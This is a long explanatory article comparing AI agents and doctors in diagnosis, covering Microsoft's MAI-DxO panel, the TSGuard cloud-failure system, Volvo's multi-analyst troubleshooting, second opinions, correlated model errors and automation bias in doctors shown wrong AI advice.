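However, checking more measurements doesn't help an agent that misreads them, and misreading was the most common mistake. Researchers who attribute errors to missing knowledge would expect this from a newcomer to the system. A language model's training covers a lot about databases in general but may include little about a particular bank's database. If memory use there is normally 90 per cent, a reading of 92 per cent means very little, but an agent without that baseline could easily blame memory. Similarly, many of the agents that looked at the wrong period had confused time zones. Kim and colleagues suggest converting the times before giving them to the agent, which would remove the need for a warning or a lesson.

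Documentation can supply some of the missing facts, but only some of it helps to distinguish one cause from another. A map of a system is more like an anatomy book, and Riddell's models did badly even with a complete map. A troubleshooting guide is closer to what the Brazilian residents studied. For the online shop, a guide might tell the engineer to list the open connections, because that distinguishes a leak from a slow database.

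Palcuie's note about the cache was a very short guide of this kind. He expected it to help with only one mistake, just as studying jaundice didn't protect residents from errors about diarrhoea. The summaries of old incidents that Meta's agent receives are more useful, since they include the evidence that distinguished the real cause from the alternatives. The large improvement from a harness that learns from earlier diagnoses of the same system also fits the knowledge side's view, although past diagnoses aren't a written guide.

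Unlike a doctor, who has to remember what a guide said, an agent can consult it during the investigation. But the agent may still not use it correctly, as the ignored lists of measurements show. An outdated guide could also mislead an agent, and even a good one may not cover a new kind of failure.

Kim and colleagues didn't test a troubleshooting guide, so their experiment can't show whether missing knowledge caused the misreadings. The claim that warnings fail for agents, as they often do for doctors, rests on that one small experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, a model already old by late 2026. Newer models may respond better to the same prompts. To compare warnings and guides fairly, researchers would give an agent a warning in some runs, a guide in others and neither in the rest, using the same failures each time. If the agent normally got 45 per cent right, they would need roughly 400 runs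 of each kind to reliably detect an improvement of ten percentage points.

Until someone does this, there is little harm in including a short warning, since it takes almost no effort. But an agent may mention the warning in its reasoning without following it, so engineers should check which measurements the agent looked at and whether it read them correctly.

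## Microsoft's panel of five simulated doctors

A harness can make an agent write down other explanations before it orders a test, instead of just warning it to consider them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system from Microsoft that does this, called MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). One language model plays a panel of five doctors, who keep a differential diagnosis and revise it as evidence arrives.

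### Evidence only on request

The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into an interview. The diagnostician, either a doctor or an AI system, starts with a few sentences about the patient. In one case, a 63-year-old woman is breathless and swollen, and scans show thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

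A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file, including the correct diagnosis. It reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it specifically, for example by requesting a full blood count rather than "blood work". The Gatekeeper doesn't interpret results or give hints. Chiu and colleagues' oral examinations worked in a similar way.

Diagnosticians often request tests that the published case doesn't mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but that revealed that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. It now makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it makes up a result, so its results may point to the right disease more clearly than real ones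 would.

A third model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because any remaining inaccuracy would hardly change the patient's treatment. The researchers also estimate the cost of each investigation, using $300 per doctor visit and one US health system's prices for tests.

### Five roles for one model

After three rounds of questions, the panel was ready to order tests for the 63-year-old woman:

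| Role | Task | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps the three likeliest diagnoses in order, with probabilities | 1. IgG4-related disease, 2. Erdheim-Chester disease, 3. lymphoma |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses | Adds general blood tests to a measurement of the antibody IgG4 |
| Dr. Challenger | Argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it | Notes that bone damage would favour Erdheim-Chester disease |
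| Dr. Stewardship | Looks for cheaper tests and rejects expensive ones that would reveal little | Approves all three tests as cheap |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent | Works silently |

The woman's IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third and put Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare build-up of immune cells in the tissues, at the top. It then ordered a biopsy and X-rays of her legs, and both results were consistent with that diagnosis. The transcript labels all three results as the Gatekeeper's inventions, so the case illustrates how the panel revises its list better than how it would cope with messy evidence.

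In each round, the panel must choose between asking, testing and diagnosing, and it may diagnose only when its certainty passes a threshold. The panel needs its list of hypotheses early, to decide what to test, whereas Riddell and colleagues' models gave their three hypotheses only at the end.

However, the same model plays every role and estimates its own certainty. If the model never generates a particular diagnosis, Dr. Challenger won't suggest it either. The arrangement therefore differs from getting second opinions from analysts who work in separate sessions.

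### Accuracy, cost and the doctors

Nori and colleagues ran the panel mainly on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. They also tested o3 and the older GPT-4o without the panel:

| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
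| Several panels on o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel was about four times as accurate as the doctors, but so was o3 alone.

The 21 doctors, from the United States and Britain, had a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The doctors typed their questions into a chat window and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They couldn't consult a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, as generalists often would with cases like these. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems did slightly better on those than on the full set.

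In an updated version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, some doctors could use references. Those with textbooks and online sources got 36 per cent right and those without got 22 per cent, compared to 83 per cent for the panel, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The ban on references therefore accounts for roughly 14 points of a 61-point gap. The study didn't include a team of specialists, so nobody knows how much of the rest would remain against one.

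The journal also picks hard, instructive cases, and every patient in them is ill. Nori and colleagues point out that they couldn't measure how often the panel would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

### How much the panel adds to the model

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29 percentage points. Adding the panel to o3 raised it by another three points, or about ten of the 304 cases, which could be due to chance. Across all the models tested, the panel added 11 points on average and helped weaker models most. The gain was statistically significant for every model except o3 and the related o4-mini.

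Combining several panels did significantly better than o3 alone. But that gives the model several attempts at each case, so a fairer comparison would be several runs of o3 alone, combined in the same way.

The panel's clearer benefit with o3 was spending 40 per cent less on tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning him and ordered a brain scan and a recording of his brain waves. It reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. From the start, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

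Some of that saving may have come from simpler differences in the instructions. When o3 worked alone, its instructions were to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. Adding a sentence asking it to save money might have produced some of the same saving. The 2025 paper also doesn't report results with one role removed, so we can't tell whether Dr. Challenger contributes anything that the ranked list doesn't.

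### Newer models and outside tests

The *Science* version includes newer models, and the panel did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, much of the improvement in the study's own data came from the underlying models, and the panel added to it. On more ordinary emergency cases, the panel got 80 per cent right and doctors got 47 per cent. But the panel did little better than the model alone on these cases, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

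The panel can still help a strong model on a particular case. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 concentrated on nerve disorders and never found the cause. The panel noticed that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, suspected scurvy and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C. Microsoft's researchers chose this example, and there may be others in which discussion led the panel to abandon a correct diagnosis.

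The one outside test of Microsoft's design was less favourable. In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the panel on 200 cases adapted from medical examination questions. With DeepSeek-V3, the panel improved the diagnoses but spent $2,460 per case on tests, compared with $1,062 for the model alone. With the smaller Llama 3.3, the panel's performance fell sharply, apparently because the model couldn't follow such complicated instructions. The panel also performed poorly on real hospital records. Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival system and had little reason to optimise Microsoft's, so this is weak evidence against the panel, but it suggests that the savings depend on the model and the cases.

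Other medical panels have had mixed results:

- *MeDxAgent* (2026) raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47.1 to 57.4 per cent in interactive diagnosis, and the design also helped Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.
- In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), two earlier panel systems brought no meaningful improvement over DeepSeek-V3 alone.
- *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) added only about a point to GPT-5.4's scores for diagnosis. When Llama 3.1 had to write summaries of hospital stays, a set-up with a devil's advocate did worst of all.

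In the studies so far, better models have gained less accuracy from a panel. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Checklists of possible diagnoses

Doctors have a simpler tool for the same purpose, the differential checklist, which lists the diseases that can cause a symptom. One for breathlessness might include heart failure, pneumonia, asthma, anaemia and a clot in the lung. Unlike SLOW, the checklist that asked doctors about their own thinking, it supplies medical knowledge. It can also remind the doctor of a disease that hasn't come to mind, which Microsoft's panel can't do for its model.

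Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, tested such checklists on 36 trainees in face and jaw surgery in Peshawar, Pakistan. All diagnosed the same ten written cases in 20 minutes, and half had a checklist for each case. The trainees averaged about 3.5 errors. Those with checklists made slightly fewer, but the difference could easily be chance. With 18 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a useful benefit.

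Earlier trials of checklists had mixed results, as Khan and colleagues note. Checklists helped medical students in two studies, and in another they helped clinicians at every level, especially novices. A pilot trial by Ely and Graber found no significant benefit, and neither did a study of doctors reading heart tracings. One plausible reason is that novices forget diseases that experienced doctors have already considered. A list of disease names also leaves out which findings separate one disease from another, the knowledge that protected the Brazilian residents.

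A longer list could also lead to more tests, and each false alarm would add a wrong explanation to investigate. Khan and colleagues couldn't measure this, because nobody orders tests in a written case. But suppose a doctor tests for ten diseases that the patient doesn't have, and each test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

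### Ordering the checks in a data centre

Engineers face the same problem when they can run dozens of checks on a failing machine. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which to run first. The system diagnoses failures in the part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where customers train and run AI models. More than half of these failures involve GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, and one error message can have many causes. In one incident, errors that seemed to come from a faulty GPU went away after a reboot and then came back. The cause was a mismatch between two versions of the driver, the software that controls the chip.

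TSGuard uses several agents and works in three stages:

1. It looks up similar past incidents and picks up to two. Their causes become its hypotheses. One agent runs the checks that engineers have assigned to each cause, and another decides whether the results confirm it.
2. If neither cause holds up, TSGuard turns to a tree of known causes, with six main branches and 97 detailed entries. It explores up to three branches at a time, starting with the likeliest, and backs out when the checks contradict a cause.
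3. If the tree fails too, the model uses the results so far to suggest causes that aren't in it. When none of those works, an engineer receives the case with a report of everything TSGuard has checked.

One customer's training job failed because a machine refused a connection. TSGuard found no useful past incident, so it used the tree to consider a network fault, a software fault and a user's mistake. It ruled out several network and software causes and confirmed that a link between GPUs had failed.

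Yang and colleagues built the database and tree from 570 incidents and tested TSGuard on the next 208, using GPT-4o. Their main score, micro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system names wrong causes or misses right ones.

| Method | Score | Average time spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| TSGuard | 0.854 | 304 seconds |
| Tree of causes only | 0.780 | 569 seconds |
| RCACopilot, which looks up past incidents | 0.656 | No checks |
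| Every available check, then a diagnosis | 0.617 | 830 seconds |
| The model o1-preview, from the description only | 0.613 | No checks |

The paper reports a 19.8 per cent gain in accuracy, but this is a gain of 19.8 percentage points, from 0.656 to 0.854. The comparison somewhat favours TSGuard, because the researchers left out the stage in which RCACopilot, an earlier system, collects evidence. That stage works only for email services. The paper's other main figure, a 63.4 per cent reduction in verification time, compares TSGuard with running every check.

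Running every check took the longest and scored about the same as running none. Yang and colleagues found that small, meaningless variations in the results often misled the model, and that it overlooked the important ones. This is another example of the false-alarm problem, and it suggests that an agent benefits from having a specific hypothesis to test.

TSGuard also depends on the causes listed in its tree. When the researchers deleted one complicated cause, a version mismatch between a machine and the software running on it, the share of those cases that TSGuard diagnosed correctly fell from 42.5 per cent to zero. For two simpler causes, it still diagnosed 75 and 94 per cent of cases correctly after the deletion, down from 100.

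The scores warrant caution for two reasons. The test incidents were old, and the paper doesn't explain how checks could detect faults that engineers had presumably repaired. Also, in both of the paper's worked examples, the incident description includes an engineer's summary that nearly names the cause. If TSGuard read those summaries, real failures would be harder for it to diagnose.

### A differential for a slow website

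Suppose the online shop's product pages normally load in 0.3 seconds but take three seconds this afternoon. The shop released a new version of the site at noon. An agent could begin with this list, and the harness could require it to look for every observation in the right-hand column before it proposes a repair:

| Possible cause | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The new version of the site | Pages were already slow at 11.30 |
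| A surge of visitors | Visitor numbers are normal for the time of day |
| An overloaded database | The database answers queries as fast as usual |
| Loss of the cache of product details | The cache hit rate hasn't changed |
| A slow outside service that supplies recommendations | Pages without recommendations are just as slow |
| A network problem between customers and the shop | The shop's own servers take three seconds to build a page |

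A trace of one slow request is a good first test because it gives evidence about several possible causes at once. If it shows that the server spent 2.7 of the three seconds waiting for the database, the outside service and the network are less likely causes. But the database may be slow because of a surge of visitors, a lost cache or a new version that sends it too many queries.

The agent then finds that visitor numbers are normal, the cache hit rate hasn't changed and the pages slowed down at 12.05. The new version is now the leading explanation, though mostly because the agent has eliminated the others. If the new version is the cause, it should send more queries per page than the old one, or slower queries, and engineers can check that on a copy of the site. If the two versions behave alike, the cause is probably missing from the list. For example, somebody may have started a database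 backup at noon.

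## Volvo's independent AI analysts and the medical second opinion

If one agent's list of possible causes leaves out the real one, a second agent that starts from scratch may find it. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless trucks at mines and construction sites, has tried using up to five agents on each failure. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*.

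An investigation starts with a ticket and a recording from the truck, which can run to several gigabytes. The ticket is a short report from someone who saw the failure. It may say only that the truck stopped unexpectedly, and the time on it can be minutes off. Some reporters add a theory about the cause. Experienced operators notice problems that aren't obvious in the logs, but their theories can be wrong. In the team's early experiments, a single agent tended to adopt the reporter's theory or settle on the first plausible explanation.

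### Five analysts in separate sessions

Volvo's system therefore hides the theory from most of its agents. One agent rewrites the ticket as a neutral description of the symptoms and stores any suspected cause separately. Ordinary programs then pick out unusual signals and events from the recording, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Up to five analysts receive the description and the timeline. They all run on Claude Sonnet 5, but each works in its own session and can't see the others' reasoning.

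| Analyst | What it does |
|---|---|
| Structured | Builds a fault tree |
| Creative | Looks for alternatives, partly with a Kepner-Tregoe comparison |
| Code | Follows messages and function calls through the truck's software |
| Regression | Looks for a recent change to the code that could have introduced the fault |
| Seed evaluator | Receives the reporter's theory and looks for evidence for and against it |

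A fault tree puts the failure at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. Any one event below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate requires all of them. For the online shop, "no free connections" would sit above an AND gate with two branches, the leak and the reduced connection limit. An agent that drew this tree would be less likely to blame the new version alone.

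A Kepner-Tregoe comparison contrasts where and when a problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but didn't. If the shop's payments time out while its order history loads normally from the same database, a proposed cause has to explain why only payments fail. A slow database would probably affect both.

Each analyst must list evidence against its own hypothesis or state that it found none. The system then merges hypotheses that describe the same mechanism, and another session of the model rates them on qualities such as how well they fit the evidence. A formula combines these ratings with the number of analysts that reached each hypothesis, so agreement raises a hypothesis's rank.

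### Results on twelve failures

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past failures, using the code as it stood just before engineers fixed each one. They compared it to a single agent that had the same model, tools and code and also gave three hypotheses.

| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file in top three hypotheses | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function in top three hypotheses | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
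| Faulty file in first hypothesis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per failure | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The analysts found the file in 10 cases and the single agent in 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysts succeeded in three cases where the single agent failed, and the reverse happened once. The researchers also didn't try running the single agent about eight times and pooling its answers, which would have cost Volvo the same.

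An analyst can find the right file and still explain the failure wrongly. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual fixes rated the analysts' top three hypotheses for each failure on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 meant the hypothesis identified the defect even if it got some of the mechanism wrong. One engineer gave at least one hypothesis a 4 or 5 in nine cases, and the other did so in only four. The stricter engineer accepted nothing the other had rejected, so they seem to have differed mainly in how much imprecision they would tolerate.

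In three cases, the analysts named a file or module that the fix had changed, but both engineers rejected every explanation. In another case, the fix involved 17 files and the analysts named none of the right locations, yet both engineers accepted the analysts' first hypothesis. The engineers didn't rate the single agent's hypotheses, so we don't know whether several analysts explain failures better than one.

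Both engineers thought the timeline narrowed the search to the right area in eight cases, including two in which they rejected all the hypotheses.

### What happened to the reporters' theories

In one case, a truck with a reduced speed limit was supposed to avoid the edge of a ramp that stood in for a dangerous drop. It stopped at the edge, but in some repeat runs it drove onto it. The reporter noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis. (Hysteresis means using different thresholds for switching something on and off, so that it doesn't flicker between the two.)

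Hysteresis was missing, but in another part of the software. The truck looks for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. The brief burst of speed had switched this search off, so the truck no longer detected the edge. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory and missed the defect. In Volvo's system, the structured analyst, which hadn't seen the theory, found the defect.

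The structured analyst could do this only because the neutral description still included the burst of speed. The agent that rewrites the ticket has to keep what the reporter saw and remove what the reporter inferred, and it can get this wrong. If a reporter writes "database slow" as if it were a symptom, the agent might keep it and pass the reporter's theory to every analyst.

In another case, testing a wrong theory led to the right answer. A safety check had stopped a truck from tipping out its load because the trailer was leaning too far. After a remote restart, the truck finished tipping although the trailer was still leaning. The reporter suspected that the unloading spot chosen for the test was the cause. While trying to disprove this, the seed evaluator discovered that a restart creates a new safety check, which reports a safe angle until a short timer runs out, and the truck could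 finish tipping before then. Three analysts that hadn't seen the reporter's theory found the same mechanism, and it ranked first.

In a third case, discarding the reporter's theory would have been a mistake, because only the seed evaluator, which had that theory, produced a hypothesis that both engineers gave the top score of 5.

Giving the theory to one analyst therefore seems sensible, and it requires only one extra agent. But only six of the 12 tickets contained a theory, and the single agent completely followed a misleading one in just one of those six.

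### Patients with a mistaken belief

A larger experiment tested what happens when a patient suggests the wrong cause. For *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a US medical exam dataset into conversations. A language model played the patient, and the model under test asked questions for three rounds before choosing one of four answers. In one version, the patient described the illness neutrally. In the other, the patient firmly believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest.

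The mistaken patients reduced the accuracy of all six models, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82 to 74 per cent, and GPT-3.5 fell from 64 to 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Depending on the model, between 47 and 81 per cent of errors matched the patient's belief, compared with about 33 per cent if the models had picked among the three wrong answers at random. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the patient's influence, because the researchers chose a tempting wrong answer for the patient to believe, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence.

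The experiment used old models, and real patients are rarely so insistent, but it is still a useful test of two remedies. Telling the models to look out for the patient's bias changed their accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects improved every model's accuracy, but by no more than 5.5 points.

The researchers also gave the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, and let it choose the answer. This raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models, though mainly because o1-mini was better at answering the questions. For the sixth, GPT-4o, accuracy fell by one point.

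The results for GPT-4o show why a second opinion should start with a new interview. o1-mini got 85 per cent right when it interviewed the mistaken patients itself, but only 73 per cent when it read GPT-4o's conversations with them. With neutral patients, the gap was two percentage points. GPT-4o's questions and replies had probably reinforced the mistaken patients' beliefs, and this then carried over into o1-mini's answers.

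### Second opinions in medicine

The best-known figures on medical second opinions come from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Van Such and colleagues (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, compared the original and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care staff had referred there. The final diagnosis was the same as the original in 12 per cent of cases, more precise in 66 per cent and distinctly different in 21 per cent.

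The Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88 per cent of referred patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. The figure is accurate, but it includes first diagnoses that were refined rather than wrong. Doctors also tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so the 21 per cent rate of changed diagnoses doesn't apply to patients in general. The review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* covers two studies of people who sought a second opinion themselves, in which the diagnosis changed in only 13 and 15 per cent of cases.

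Van Such and colleagues don't describe hiding the first diagnosis from the specialists, and a referral normally includes it. The specialists may also have had new test results and more time. The study therefore shows how often a referral changes the diagnosis, but not how many of those changes come from a fresh look at the same evidence. The researchers also treated the final diagnosis as correct without an independent check.

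Knowing the first opinion can make the second one worse. Elmore and colleagues tested this with specialists who diagnose skin biopsies (*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, 2022). According to Healio (2022), 149 pathologists examined biopsies without any earlier diagnosis, then saw the same biopsies more than a year later together with another specialist's opinion.

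The pathologists tended to move towards that opinion, whether it was more or less serious than their own, and this led some to abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that the effect was similar among pathologists who had said earlier diagnoses didn't influence them at all. Elmore and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants an independent second opinion should hide the first one.

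### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening offers much larger samples. Two people usually read each mammogram in Europe, while only one usually does in the United States. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, and a woman had further tests if either reader wanted them.

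The first readers picked out 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers added 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. They therefore found 13 per cent more cancers but also sent 530 more women without cancer for tests. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, because many were small and slow-growing.

In England, only some second readers are blind to the first decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and unblinded second reading using records from 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no problem, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

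This matters because disagreements go to a third reader or a group, and if the second reader simply follows the first, the case doesn't get that extra check. However, the researchers found no clear difference in how many cancers the two arrangements detected. Screening centres chose whether to use blind reading, so other differences between them may also have affected the results. An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found that blind double reading detected 83 per cent of cancers and non-blind reading 76 per cent, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps.

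### How shared errors weaken a second opinion

Hiding the first opinion prevents copying, but two reviewers may still make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, measures how strongly the errors go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the reviewers always fail on the same cases. If each reviewer is wrong with probability p, then:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

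If two reviewers are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12 per cent of cases (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12). That is three times the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

| Correlation | Both right | Only one wrong | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 6% |
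| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Correlated reviewers also disagree less, so they give fewer warnings that something needs another look. At a correlation of 0.5, they disagree half as often as independent reviewers.

The last column assumes a yes-or-no question, where two wrong reviewers must give the same answer. Most failures have many possible causes, which makes agreement more informative. If two independent reviewers each chose at random among ten wrong causes when they erred, they would choose the same wrong cause in only 0.4 per cent of cases. But a misleading clue can lead both reviewers to the same wrong cause.

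### Pooling independent diagnoses

Doctors who work separately seem to make different enough mistakes for pooling their diagnoses to help. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each person ranked possible diagnoses without seeing anyone else's list. The researchers then combined the lists, giving a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place.

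Individuals had the correct diagnosis in their top three 62.5 per cent of the time. Pairs did so about 75 per cent of the time, and groups of nine did so 85.6 per cent of the time. Pairs of non-specialists (77.7 per cent) did better than single specialists working in their own field (66.3 per cent).

Groups of nine still did about 20 points better than individuals when the researchers counted only each person's first choice and the group's first choice. Counting only first choices removes the unfair advantage a combined list has if some individuals name only one or two diagnoses. It is harder to tell whether pooling works as well when doctors have to gather the evidence themselves, as they do outside teaching cases.

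Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added language models to such groups. They used 2,133 cases from the same website and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The doctors and models again answered independently, and software combined their lists, giving more weight to sources that had been more accurate on other cases.

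Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and a single doctor listed it in about a third of those. Pairs of models were also more likely than pairs of a model and a doctor to make the same wrong first choice.

The best model gained the least from a doctor's help, so the benefit may be smaller with the much stronger models of late 2026. The benefit may also depend on doctors and models answering separately. No doctor in this study saw a model's diagnosis before giving their own, unlike a doctor who reviews an AI's answer.

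### Different models, similar mistakes

Choosing models from different companies makes their opinions more independent, but by less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers.

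Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on a "wrong" one. Still, when both models choose a plausible wrong answer, the second doesn't catch the first one's error.

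*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. If two diagnosticians were each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, both would be wrong in about 16 per cent of cases. None of this research tested troubleshooting, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

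### What agreement between copies can prove

Two copies of the same model are likely to have even more in common. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed an exercise in which graduate students put the same questions to a model 50 times. On a set of hard science questions with four possible answers, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers were the same in 77 per cent of the results. In 48 per cent of those, the shared answer was wrong.

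GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48 per cent of the time overall and only 52 per cent of the time when at least 40 answers agreed. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when students told it to reason step by step, such strong agreement raised the chance of a correct answer from 58 to 72 per cent. Agreement was also a better guide on mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers. These are closer to troubleshooting, which also has many possible answers.

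Newer models make fewer errors, but repeating the question may not correct the ones that remain. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from the US law school admission test five times each. It got 97.4 per cent right on its first try, and taking the most common of its five answers corrected none of those errors.

Running the copies in separate sessions doesn't solve this. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model may have a stable bias toward one wrong answer. Copies with that bias are likely to give the same wrong answer even though they don't influence each other.

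Agreement between copies is good evidence that an answer isn't a fluke of one run. If one copy misreads a number or invents a log entry, the others will often not make the same mistake. But agreement can't show that the model has all the evidence it needs or can interpret it correctly, because every copy may have the same gap.

Volvo's analysts are probably more independent than identical copies, since they use different methods. However, they share a model and start from the same timeline. In an earlier version, each analyst searched the recording separately, which cost about $21 per failure. Sharing the timeline cut that by more than half, but an omission from it can now affect every analyst. The timeline contains mostly unusual events, so it may leave out a message that never arrived or a reading that looked normal. The analysts can still search the logs for what was left out, but they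 need a reason to do so.

More than one analyst contributed to eight of the nine hypotheses that engineers accepted. This is weaker support for counting votes than it seems, because agreement had helped those hypotheses reach the top three. Seegers and colleagues also don't report how many of the rejected hypotheses had several supporters.

A better test is whether the system ranked correct hypotheses above wrong ones. The more lenient engineer accepted the top-ranked hypothesis in seven of nine cases, compared with about five expected from a random order. Judged by the stricter engineer, the ranking did no better than chance. In the case of the truck at the ramp, the correct explanation ranked third because only one analyst had found it.

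Engineers can reasonably use agreement to decide which hypothesis to test first, as long as they still run the test. In the ramp case, they could check whether the search for dangerous ground was running when the truck reached the edge. If the lone analyst was right, the search should have been off, whereas a simple braking fault would give no reason to expect that. Seegers and colleagues suggest that future work recreate failures in simulation to test the hypotheses.

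## Doctors who are shown a wrong AI diagnosis

The online shop's agent couldn't roll back the payment program without an engineer's approval. That approval protects the shop only if the engineer would notice a wrong diagnosis, which may be hard when the agent has done most of the investigating and its explanation sounds reasonable. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Researchers have tested for it by deliberately showing doctors wrong advice.

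### Flawed advice in three cases out of six

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions as well as the usual references. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to have access to the original suggestions. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

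*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, which is usually fatal, and cited a recording of her muscles' electrical activity, though the case contained no such recording.

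Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Original advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% |

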